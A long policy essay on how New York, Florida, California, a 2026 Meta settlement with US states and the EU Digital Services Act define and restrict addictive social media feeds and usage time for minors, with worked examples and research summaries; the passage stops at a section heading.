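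Legislators can also list specific features instead of defining the harm, and a company can check its own app for those features. Florida bars children under 14 from social media platforms that have certain "addictive features". In October 2026, a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce the ban (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026). The judges held that the law doesn't regulate the content on platforms.

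## Laws that restrict personalized feeds and listed features

New York, California and Florida have each passed a law that restricts the data a feed uses, or features such as autoplay. Under such a law, the state does not have to prove that a particular feed made a particular child lose control. It relies instead on a general link between the design and the harm. If that link is weak, even a clearly written law will restrict the wrong products.

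### What makes a feed "addictive" in New York

The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) opens with a statement of intent about feeds that predict what will "keep users engaged for as long as possible". But its legal definition covers feeds that use information about the viewer or the viewer's device to select or prioritize users' posts, and doesn't mention prediction or engagement. The selection need only be based "in part" on such information, so a company can't avoid the definition by giving personal data a small weight. Platforms may not show such a feed to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent.

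Several exceptions narrow the definition. A service may show posts from accounts the user follows, answer a search, play the next item in a creator's series and deliver private messages. It may also use information that is not persistently tied to the user or device and doesn't concern past interactions with posts. Some of these exceptions no longer apply once the company adds other personal data to the ranking:

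| Feed | "Addictive"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts the user follows | No | The user chose the accounts |
| Posts from the same accounts, ordered by predicted watch time | Yes | The prediction uses the viewer's history |
| The platform's most-watched videos, identical for everyone | No | The ranking uses nothing about the viewer |
| Results of a search for "fractions" | No | They respond only to the search |
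| The same results, reordered by what the user has watched | Yes | They also depend on the viewer's history |
| Videos on topics the user picked from a list | Probably | The exceptions mention particular posts, authors, pages and groups, but not topics |

Some guides for companies add an objective to New York's definition of a covered feed. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) describes the covered feeds as ones that use personalization "to maximize user engagement". PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act* describes them as ranking content "in a way that extends time on platform". The statute's definition contains neither condition, so a company would be unwise to assume its feed is exempt because it pursues another goal.

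### Harmless feeds it catches and harmful ones it misses

New York's definition of an "addictive" feed covers some feeds that are not designed to prolong use. For example, an app where students post worked solutions to math problems might choose solutions for each student based on that student's past mistakes, and end the session once the student gets three problems right in a row. Its feed would be "addictive" under the definition because it uses personal information to select users' posts.

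The definition probably also covers ranking by what users say they want to see, which Milli and colleagues tried, because a stated preference is information associated with a user. If so, a platform would need parents' consent to rank teenagers' feeds this way, just as it would to rank them by watch time.

Suppose an app shows the newest posts from followed accounts and sends each user 80 notifications a day. Its feed isn't "addictive" under New York's law, however often users feel compelled to check it. Judge Brooks observed in the Arkansas case that even a feed in date order can reward checking unpredictably. New York's restriction on notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. applies only to platforms with "addictive" feeds, and only to notifications "concerning an addictive feed", so it wouldn't stop this app from notifying a teenager at 3 a.m.

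The definition also excludes a video service that shows only its own programs, because users didn't create or share them. Such a service can choose each episode to maximize viewing time and start it automatically.

New York could exempt the math app by restricting only feeds that maximize engagement. But then the state would have to prove what each company's system maximizes, which the current definition does not require. A narrower exception for educational services would be easier to apply, though companies would argue over what counts as educational.

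### How the 20% test works

New York's restrictions apply only to platforms where "addictive" feeds reach the 20% threshold in the attorney general's final rules of July 2026. Law firms disagree about what the percentage measures. Crowell & Moring refers to 20% of "user traffic interactions", while Covington & Burling, on its blog Inside Privacy, says the threshold is 20% or more of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform over any six-month period.

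Time is almost certainly the correct measure. News Photos Features' *NYS Governor Hochul, AG James Announce Safe for Kids Act Rules* reprints the state's announcement, which also refers to time, as does the industry's complaint that nobody can measure the share in advance. The difference matters because people often watch a feed passively and do most of their tapping elsewhere. A feed could account for 30% of users' time on a service but only 10% of their interactions.

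Here are two invented services near the threshold:

| | Recipe forum | Messaging app |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per user per month | 120 | 1,800 |
| Minutes in a personalized feed | 25 | 340 |
| Share of time | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| Covered? | Yes | No |

The law covers only the recipe forum, even though the messaging app's users spend almost 14 times as long in a personalized feed as the forum's users do. A test based on minutes per user would reverse the result.

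The forum could also fall below the threshold without changing its feed. If it added a chat tab where people spent another 10 minutes a month, the feed's share would drop to 25 out of 130 minutes, or 19.2%. A large company could do the same by combining a feed with a popular messaging service.

The result also depends on how a company averages across users. Suppose 10 heavy users each spend 100 hours on a service, 30 of them in the feed, while 90 light users each spend one hour there and never open the feed. Pooling everyone's time gives 300 out of 1,090 hours, or 28%. Averaging each person's share gives 3%. Inside Privacy's wording suggests pooling, which gives heavy users more influence on the result. That seems sensible for a law about excessive use. But the calculation includes all monthly active users, so adults' habits can determine whether a platform must change what it shows to teenagers.

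Under the statute, the attorney general must also consider a platform's size, finances and technical ability when deciding which methods of checking age are reasonable. PRIVO, which sells compliance services, says certain platforms may be exempt. An operator that loses its exemption, for example by growing, has 180 days to comply the first time and 30 days each time after that.

Even if a law clearly defines the feed it restricts, platforms must know which users are minors to apply it. New York's SAFE for Kids rules allow age checks to misclassify as adults up to 1% of children aged 8 to 13 and up to 15% of 17-year-olds, according to ZwillGen. A company that meets this standard could therefore still show the restricted feed to those minors. NetChoice objects in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that adults will also have to hand over sensitive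 information, because a platform can't identify minors without checking everyone.

### Florida's combination of features and heavy use

Florida's House Bill 3, from 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on covered platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A platform is covered only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Users can upload content or see what other users post or do.
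- The platform uses algorithms that analyze user data to select content.
- It has at least one listed feature: infinite scrolling, push notifications, visible counts of reactions or shares, autoplay or live-streaming.
- At least 10% of its daily active users under 16 average two hours or more on the days they use it.

Most social media platforms have at least one of the five features, so the usage condition mostly determines which ones the law covers. The chronological app with 80 notifications a day still wouldn't be covered, because although Florida's law lists push notifications, the app doesn't analyze user data to select content.

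Florida's usage test depends on who counts as a daily active user, which the state defines as someone who used the platform on at least 80% of days in the past year. A 13-year-old who spends two hours on an app six days a week, or 12 hours in total, therefore counts as a heavy user. Another who spends five hours on it every school day, or 25 hours a week, is left out of the calculation because five days out of seven is only 71%.

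Suppose 120 of a platform's 1,000 daily users under 16 meet the two-hour average. The platform is covered because 12% is above the 10% threshold. It could get below the threshold by helping at least 21 of these heavy users cut down, an incentive that New York's law doesn't provide. It could also do so by attracting 300 more users under 16 who visit daily but briefly. The heavy users would then make up 9.2% of the 1,300, even though none of them had cut down.

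A company can calculate these figures from its logs if it knows its users' ages. But the test partly measures outcomes, so a platform can move in or out of coverage without changing its design.

A federal judge blocked the Florida law in June 2025, but an appeals court let the state enforce it that November while the case continued. The October 2026 ruling again favored the state.

### California's list and the courts

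California's Senate Bill 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, defines an addictive feed in nearly the same way as New York's law does and also requires a parent's consent. The Washington Examiner's *Federal court partially blocks California law requiring social media age verification* lists the act's other measures: a default limit of one hour a day on personalized feeds, no notifications at night or during school hours, hidden like counts, private profiles and, from 2027, age checks. Courts have ruled differently on these measures.

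The Northern District of California (2024) blocked parts of the act, including its limits on notifications, the day before it was due to take effect. The judge noted that during the prohibited hours, ESPN could still notify a teenager that a favorite team had won, but Facebook could not. A law that lists features precisely can therefore fail because it applies to too few companies.

In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) let most of the rest of Senate Bill 976 stand. The judges rejected NetChoice's argument that "addictive feed" was pejorative and gave companies no standard to follow. The same court later ruled against parts of California's design code, but the two rulings are consistent because that code's test of detriment depends on how a child reacts. In Senate Bill 976, "addictive" is only a label, and the definition would work equally well if the legislature had called such feeds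 "personalized".

The rule on like counts was just as clear, but it failed. According to the legal blog Internet Cases, the Ninth Circuit found that the rule restricted speech based on its content, so the state had to show that hiding the counts was the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health, and it hadn't. The requirement for private profiles survived. Legislators who replace a vague harm with a clearly defined feature still have to show that they can regulate that feature.

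### Whether a personalized feed is speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated content moderation, such as removing certain posts, as protected speech, much like a newspaper's editorial choices. Meta (2025) relies on this ruling to challenge the California law. It argues that its feeds are edited compilations of other people's speech, each affected by Meta's own "expressive choices", and that the law stops it from making them for users aged 13 to 17.

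But the majority in *Moody* said in a footnote that it was not considering feeds that simply respond to users' behavior. Techdirt (2026), a technology blog critical of the California law, calls the footnote's language awkward and says the majority left recommendation feeds for a later case.

The Ninth Circuit concluded from *Moody* that some personalized feeds may be expressive and others not, depending on how each one works. NetChoice couldn't litigate that question on behalf of its members, because a court would need evidence about each member's algorithm. NetChoice also failed to show that the law was unconstitutional in most of its applications. Meta, TikTok, Google and YouTube then sued in their own names.

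Judge Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused on August 5 to block the provisions on personalized feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, quotes him describing such a feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors believe that cats are good. He contrasted this with a decision to bar posts about self-harm, which expresses a value.

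The reasoning fits a feed that ranks only by predicted watch time, but less well a feed that weighs engagement against something else, as Instagram's and X's do. Someone at each company chose the weights, although it is debatable whether that choice conveys a message or just improves a product.

Under this approach, a company's objective matters again even though the legislature left it out of the definition. A feed that only pursues engagement gets the weakest protection, and one that applies the company's own standards may get more. A company could try to exploit this by adding a token standard to its formula, such as an endorsement term whose weight is too small to reorder posts A and B. A judge might give the feed more protection because of a choice that had no effect on what users saw.

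Other critics focus on teenagers' rights instead of the companies'. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed jointly with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The three groups argue that the law keeps young people from using the internet to its full potential by denying them recommendations. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, also objects that minors will find it harder to reach lawful content they seem to enjoy.

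New York answers in its announcement that minors will still have access to all the same content. They can search for posts or follow the people who write them, whereas Florida's law keeps younger children off covered platforms altogether. But the access New York preserves does little for a teenager who doesn't know what to search for, and one who wants recommendations on a sensitive subject may be unwilling to ask a parent for consent.

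Davila refused a second request later in August, finding that the companies had not shown that complying during their appeal would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies argued their case at the Ninth Circuit in September. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California replied on October 6 that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". It is harder to establish that these feeds cause harm than to establish that a feed is personalized, and experiments on chronological feeds provide only some of the evidence.

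### What happened when people got chronological feeds

Before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues randomly assigned consenting adult users of Facebook and Instagram to spend three months with either their usual feed or one that showed the newest posts first. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* People with the usual Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). On Instagram the reduction was about a ninth.

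This is good evidence that personalized ranking increases use, but not that the extra use was compulsive. In Kleinberg's model, time spent can fall because a feed becomes less tempting or less useful. A drop of a fifth is also fairly small for someone who can't stop, since a person who used Facebook for five hours a day would still use it for about four.

The chronological feed also showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Political attitudes barely changed. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ordinary feed may have been more trustworthy than usual.

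An earlier test inside Facebook had a different result. In 2018 a researcher largely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, according to documents that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz described in 2021. Those users hid 50% more posts and spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting. The loss of quality may be smaller on Twitter, where readers in Milli's study rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly above the newest ones. How much people miss personalization probably depends on the platform and on how many accounts they follow.

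Turning a feed off may also fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues describe a seven-week experiment with almost 5,000 American users of X in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made some of their political views more conservative, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect on their views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and those accounts stayed in their feeds after the switch.

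The same thing could happen under New York's law. A 15-year-old who followed 300 accounts on a personalized feed's recommendation will still see posts from those accounts, in date order, because the law treats each follow as the user's own choice. A new user who has never had the personalized feed may have quite a different experience under the same rule.

These experiments didn't measure compulsive use among teenagers. If New York's law takes effect in January, researchers could measure it by comparing people just under 18 with people just over. The comparison would understate the effect of losing the feed, since some 17-year-olds will keep it. For example, if 15% of 17-year-olds pass as adults and 40% of the rest get a parent's consent, only 51% will lose the feed. If losing the feed lowers compulsive use from 10% to 8%, the measured fall would then be about one percentage point instead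 of two.

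## Limits on hours of use

A limit on hours applies no matter how a feed ranks its posts. In August 2026 Meta agreed to such a limit for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook, in settlements with 48 US states.

The states accused Meta of misleading the public about its platforms' risks, using features that "induce compulsive use" in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). A trial involving four of the states was in its second week when the parties settled, with Meta admitting no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on August 26, the day they filed it, and found the deal "fair, reasonable, and equitable", according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. The *Joint Motion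 to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) lists 29 states as plaintiffs. Other states need their own judgments before Meta pays them, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

News reports give different totals for the payments, partly because Texas settled separately. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas's settlement of more than $1 billion brings the maximum to about $18 billion. Meta describes about $12.7 billion of this as guaranteed. The other $5.3 billion depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and contribute money themselves. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion,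 so the guaranteed payments will average a little more than two days' revenue a year.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main limits for users under 18, which only a parent can lift:

| | Agreed default | If other platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

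Meta must also show teenagers a notice after 15 minutes and interrupt them with pauses at 60 and 90 minutes. By default, it can't send them notifications during school hours or between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Most of these duties last ten years and apply only in the United States.

These are rules in the strict sense, and Meta can check its software against them. They are also precise enough that $5.3 billion depends on whether two competitors adopt similar rules.

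### What counts as a minute

Even a two-hour limit needs definitions. The consent judgment adds together time on Facebook and Instagram, and time on a teenager's linked accounts. It leaves out messaging, and it leaves out videos of at least 22 minutes that nobody has artificially extended. Here is how an invented 15-year-old might spend a Saturday:

| Activity | Minutes spent | Minutes counted |
|---|---|---|
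| Short videos on Instagram | 65 | 65 |
| Facebook feed, on a linked account | 35 | 35 |
| Messages to friends | 50 | 0 |
| A 45-minute concert film | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 195 | 100 |

She has spent more than three hours in the apps and still has 20 minutes left. A friend who watched short videos for two hours and did nothing else has no time left.

Meta excluded messaging from both the daily limit and the night-time block, saying this lets teenagers stay in touch with friends and family. A student who messages friends until 2 a.m. every night and is too tired to learn the next day could count as a compulsive user under South Carolina's law, but Meta's limits would not stop her.

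The exception for long videos separates a film or a lecture from a stream of clips, and 22 minutes is about the length of a half-hour television episode without its commercials. Without the words about artificial extension, someone could avoid the time limit by looping a one-minute clip 22 times. But those words also bring back some of the uncertainty that a time limit was supposed to remove. Forty clips of 33 seconds each, watched one at a time, would use up 22 minutes of the daily allowance. If a creator joined them into a single video, whether it used up the allowance would depend on whether joining clips is artificial extension or ordinary editing.

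Counting time across linked accounts prevents a teenager from getting another two hours by switching between them, but an account that Meta hasn't linked to her would presumably start from zero. The limit also requires Meta to know who is a teenager. According to Calvert, it covers people whose actual or predicted age is 13 to 17, but a 16-year-old whom Meta's software classifies as an adult has no limit. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the agreement sets targets for how often Meta may make this mistake.

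These difficulties don't make the rule unworkable. A company can decide once whether compilations count and program the answer, which it can't do for the question of whether a feature "evokes" compulsion. But even a simple number such as two hours depends on several choices about what to count, and companies or teenagers can exploit each one.

### What the agreement doesn't define

The states sued over compulsive use, but the agreement doesn't define compulsive use or addiction. It also doesn't limit what the feed may optimize during the two hours. Teenagers keep the personalized feed unless they choose one that isn't personalized. New York's law makes the non-personalized feed the default and requires a parent's consent for a personalized one.

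The agreement comes closest to describing the harm in its provisions on the pauses, which are meant to address "excessive, mindless, or unintended" use, but that phrase sets no threshold. The agreement presumes that Meta has complied if it follows and documents a review process for the pauses. The other side would normally have to disprove this, so any dispute would begin with Meta's records of its process rather than the number of teenagers who still scroll for longer than they intended.

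This arrangement avoids the problem that defeated the laws in Arkansas and California, because Meta can know what to do without a judge first deciding what "mindless" means. But Meta could carry out every step without changing the amount of mindless use. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". He compared the daily limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes. He also expects some teenagers to be distressed when the app stops, because its recommendations will have left them craving more.

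A company could keep maximizing time under a limit on hours of use. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 use an app for four hours a day and 900 use it for 40 minutes, a total of 1,000 hours. A limit of two hours a day halves the heavy users' time, and the total falls to 800 hours. If the company then changes its feed so that the other 900 stay for about 53 minutes, the total returns to 1,000. Nobody has exceeded the limit, and the company has recovered the lost hours from users who had no problem before. The change could be good for those 900 if they value the extra 13 minutes, but the limit allows it whether they do or not.

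A two-hour limit can also be too loose or too strict for a particular person. A teenager who loses sleep or neglects homework because of 90 minutes of scrolling stays within the limit. Some of the intense users in the WHO survey of schoolchildren would reach it without having any problem. An exception that lets parents lift the limit helps these users, but only if the parents know whether the use is harmful.

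JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that an independent auditor with access to Meta's data, systems and staff will review the company's compliance and report to a committee of state attorneys general. Courts can enforce the terms, which makes them more than a company policy, and the courts' willingness to do so may matter. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that the day before the settlement, the states showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck he had co-written on how to respond to regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing it.

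The agreement is also a poor guide to what a legislature could impose. Meta consented to it, and Calvert reports a criticism that a statute requiring some of the same changes would violate the First Amendment. JURIST adds that the agreement expressly doesn't set a legal standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, and that individuals and school districts can still bring their own claims.

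### How earlier limits worked

A Virginia law set to take effect on January 1, 2026, limited users under 16 to one hour a day on each social media service by default, and let parents raise or lower the limit. NetChoice sued, and a federal judge blocked the law on free speech grounds early in 2026. A one-hour limit is precise, so the legal problem, as with California's rule on like counts, was what the law restricted rather than how it was worded.

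Asian governments have had longer experience with limits, mostly on video games. From 2019 China allowed minors 90 minutes of online play on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, with none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect using records of more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts. After the rules took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week. The team had decided in advance that only a doubling would matter in practice, so they didn't treat this as a real increase, but they found no sign of the reduction the government wanted.

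The records didn't show players' ages, which limits what the study can show about children. If minors held a fifth of the heavily used accounts and the rules stopped half of them from playing heavily, the number of heavily used accounts would fall by only 10%, and a general rise in gaming among adults could hide that drop. Children could also have kept playing as much as before by switching to adults' accounts. The study doesn't cover the stricter limits China introduced in 2021, which allow minors only one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

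From 2011, South Korea's "shutdown law" barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours that Meta has now accepted. In *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents*, Choi, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2018) concluded from national surveys that the law's long-term effect on internet use was too small to matter in practice. The law didn't cover mobile phone games, which became far more popular during those years, and children could log in with a parent's identity number. South Korea abolished the law at the start of 2022.

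Meta's limits may work better than either, because Meta controls its apps on every device and can recognize a teenager by behavior as well as by a stated birthday. But a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can still open TikTok. The contingent $5.3 billion addresses this gap. It also serves Meta's interest, since a limit that only one company observes sends its users to competitors. A study of the settlement's effects would have to measure teenagers' total time across apps. If a teenager spends an hour less on Instagram and 50 minutes more on TikTok, Meta's logs will show a 60-minute reduction, although the teenager's total time fell by only 10 minutes.

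These results differ from those of Allcott and colleagues, whose participants cut their use by 16% after setting limits for themselves. Those participants were adults who mostly wanted the limits to work. Limits are harder to enforce on teenagers who want to get round them.

### Whether less time is the right measure of a pause

Meta's notices and pauses are a milder kind of limit. At the trial, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of promoting an earlier feature, "Take a Break", that very few teenagers used, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety* (2026). The new pauses remove one obstacle because teenagers don't have to sign up for them, but it is still unclear how an interruption affects the person who gets it.

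*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of interruption on 104 people over seven days. The participants installed an Android app that detected continuous scrolling through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. After 15 minutes, the point at which Meta will show its first notice, the app chose one of the three interruptions at random. One was a pop-up that encouraged the user to take a break. The other two intensified over three and a half minutes, one making the video harder to see and the other making the phone vibrate more strongly.

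The researchers measured how soon people stopped and asked them afterwards whether the interruption had been useful, fitted their goals, left them in control, satisfied them or provoked resistance. They consider reduced time too narrow a test on its own, because people who feel controlled by an intervention tend to dismiss it, switch it off and return to their old habits.

The pop-up stopped people soonest, but their opinion of it fell quickly if they didn't act on it at once. People took longer to stop when the video gradually faded, but their opinion of that design held steady for longer. Among participants with low impulsivity, the type of interruption made little difference. Highly impulsive participants responded best to the pop-up, perhaps because the gradual changes were too subtle for them. This result is mildly encouraging for Meta's explicit notices, since impulsive people are more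 prone to compulsive use. But the participants had volunteered for a study of scrolling, and a week is too short to show whether people learn to ignore a notice they will see every day for years.

In the invented feeds from Kleinberg's model, a regulator who counted only minutes would judge a pause successful even when it left the user worse off. One session of cooking lessons would hold the user's interest for ten minutes and then run for one more on impulse. If a pause ends it after five minutes, the user spends six fewer minutes on the feed but is 1.5 units worse off, because they lose five valuable minutes (worth 2.5 units) and avoid only one unwanted minute (which would have left them 1 unit worse off). A session of prank clips would hold the user's interest for two minutes and then run for nine on impulse. If a pause ends it after two minutes, the user spends nine fewer minutes on the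 feed and is nine units better off.

An interruption can even increase use, as it did in the campaign of celebrity bedtime videos that Luo and colleagues studied. One of China's largest short-video platforms ran the experiment from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the videos, which were generally under 30 seconds long. For a random 10% of users, the software slightly raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping once the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

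Only 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Yet besides the rise of almost 15% in late-night use, overall use rose by 2.18% during the campaign week. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the platform, that is more than two extra minutes daily.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by gaps in the recommender's data about users before the campaign. Suppose the system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos. It rarely shows them, so it gets little data to correct its estimate. A bonus can break this cycle. In a made-up example, a video needs a score of 50 to enter the feed, and a reminder featuring a celebrity scores 46. A bonus of 5 lifts it to 51, and the user watches it to the end. The system raises its estimate of the user's interest, and the next week other celebrity videos score above 50 without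 any bonus. After the bonus ends, the user's feed permanently has more videos that are hard to stop watching. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration" because the campaign made the system show content it would otherwise have left out.

Meta's pauses interrupt the feed, while this campaign's bedtime messages were videos within it and gave the recommender a new kind of content to learn about. But a pause also produces new data on which users come back afterwards and what they had been watching. A system that maximizes return visits could learn from that data which posts bring people back soonest and show more of them. The agreement allows this because it doesn't limit what the feed optimizes.

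The length of a test matters for the same reason. Luo and colleagues followed users for two months, so they could see that the increase outlasted the campaign. An experiment that ended with the first pause would record only whether the user closed the app, and would miss anything the recommender had learned by the following week. Meta could detect such an effect by comparing total use, sleep and regret over several months between users who get pauses and a holdout group who don't. But if Meta trained one shared recommender on data from both groups, what it learned from the pauses could also change the holdout group's feed, and the experiment would then understate the effect.

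## Risk assessments and jury verdicts in place of a fixed definition

Meta's two-hour limit is easy to check, but it leaves the company free to optimize its feeds for anything. Legislators can instead tell companies in general terms to prevent harm and let someone else judge afterwards whether they did enough. In the European Union a regulator makes that judgment, while in the United States people who sue the platforms ask juries to make it. Both systems can operate before anyone has agreed on a definition of addiction.

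### When it is cheaper to decide later

In 1992 the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow explained when a standard takes less work than a rule. Legislators who write a rule work out once, before anyone acts, what the law should forbid. If they write a standard, companies and judges have to work that out whenever the question comes up. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, so it suits situations that are frequent and alike, while a standard suits those that are rare, varied or quick to change.

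Suppose it takes €10 million of research to work out when autoplay does more harm than good. If legislators write a rule, they pay for that research at the start, and each later decision costs €0.1 million. A standard costs €1 million to draft, but each decision costs another €1 million because the parties have to argue the question again. For n decisions, the rule costs 10 + 0.1n million euros and the standard costs 1 + n million, so the totals are equal at ten decisions.

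| Invented situation | Cost of rule | Cost of standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 decisions | €10.3 million | €4 million |
| 50 decisions about the same design | €15 million | €51 million |
| 50 decisions, with new research and a new rule for every five | €105 million | €51 million |

Decisions here include those a company makes with its own lawyers, even if no case reaches court. Autoplay works much the same way on every platform, which favors a rule, while ranking formulas differ between companies and can change within weeks, so a standard suits them better.

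These calculations leave out the harm from mistakes. A bad rule produces the same error in every case. Under a vague standard, a cautious company may remove a harmless feature while a bolder competitor keeps a harmful one.

### Europe's duty to look for risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services. They must do so at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks.

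The act defines neither systemic risk nor addictive design. It comes closest in its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles. In the final text (Council of the European Union, 2022), these mention interfaces that "may cause addictive behaviour" in minors and interfaces that "may stimulate behavioural addictions" in users generally. They also refer to "serious negative consequences" for a person's well-being, but set no threshold for "serious".

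*Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act* (Pałka and Ilczuk, 2026) argues that the act already protects individual well-being, public mental health and a fundamental right to mental integrity, none of which depends on a diagnosis. It cites an estimate that about 7% of adolescents in 29 countries meet clinical criteria for problematic use, and a survey in which 57% of British girls and 37% of boys agreed with the statement "I think I'm addicted to social media". A law based on clinical criteria would ignore most of those British teenagers. Under a duty to assess risk, a regulator can ask what the company did about teenagers who meet the criteria and about those who don't but think they are addicted.

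A company can also breach the duty before anyone has measured any harm. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching and liking videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, accused TikTok of failing to assess the risks before the launch, and didn't have to show that the points had addicted anyone.

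### How Meta and TikTok classified the risk

Because the act doesn't define the risk, each company tries to define it first. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) compares the risk reports that Instagram, Facebook and TikTok produced from 2023 to 2025.

Meta didn't list mental well-being as a separate risk because, it explained, effects on health could arise in every area it assessed. Instead, it counted them when scoring the severity of other risks. That is a defensible way to organize a report, but Isola found that Meta never analyzed how its engagement features affect well-being and described no specific measures against compulsive use.

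TikTok's first report listed ten risks, none of which explicitly concerned excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened an investigation into its design, the company added a category for age-appropriate content and "online well-being". The measures in that category included a default screen-time tool set at 60 minutes a day for minors. In 2025 TikTok renamed the category "risk related to online engagement" but left the measures largely unchanged.

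The investigation may have prompted TikTok to add the category, though the company didn't say so. A company can describe a risk better without doing much more to reduce it. Isola considers much of the platforms' compliance symbolic.

### What the guidelines say about engagement signals

A separate article of the act requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety* (2025) explain how. Following them is voluntary and doesn't guarantee compliance, but the Commission has committed to using them as a benchmark, which puts them between a rule and a standard. Some parts are as specific as a statute, such as the provision that a minor's account should have autoplay, push notifications, like counts, "streaks" and read receipts turned off by default.

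The advice on recommender systems comes closer to the optimization target than New York's definition of a feed does. It separates two kinds of data:

- "Implicit engagement-based signals" infer what users like from what they do, such as how long they view a post or how often they click.
- "Explicit user-provided signals" are deliberate statements of preference, such as survey answers, chosen topics and requests to see less of something.

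Platforms should give priority to explicit signals. They should use implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests.

In the invented example of posts A and B, A would hold a user for longer and B would be more likely to earn the user's later endorsement. New York's definition would probably cover a feed that ranked them either way, but the guidelines favor ranking by endorsement, which puts B first. The guidelines also cover Instagram's prediction of whether someone will stay on a post for ten seconds, which a ban on viewing time would miss. The prediction is inferred from behavior, so it counts as implicit.

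But "priority" isn't quantified, so a company could add endorsement to its formula with too little weight to put B first. It could also choose the explicit signals that bring the most visits. Meta did something similar when it approved a bundle of changes, including a prediction of sharing, because sessions rose.

The guidelines partly address this, because they also recommend that platforms consider minors' needs when setting a recommender's objectives and deciding how to evaluate it, and that they prioritize measures of accuracy, diversity, inclusivity and fairness. But accuracy depends on what the system is meant to predict, and a system that predicts viewing time very well is also accurate.

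The European Commission counts a tool that helps minors manage their time as effective only if it discourages them from staying on longer. The celebrity bedtime videos that Luo and colleagues studied would have failed this test because late-night use went up, no matter how many reminders the platform had sent. But the test sets no minimum reduction and measures only time, so a pause that cut short a useful cooking lesson would pass.

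### The findings against TikTok and Meta

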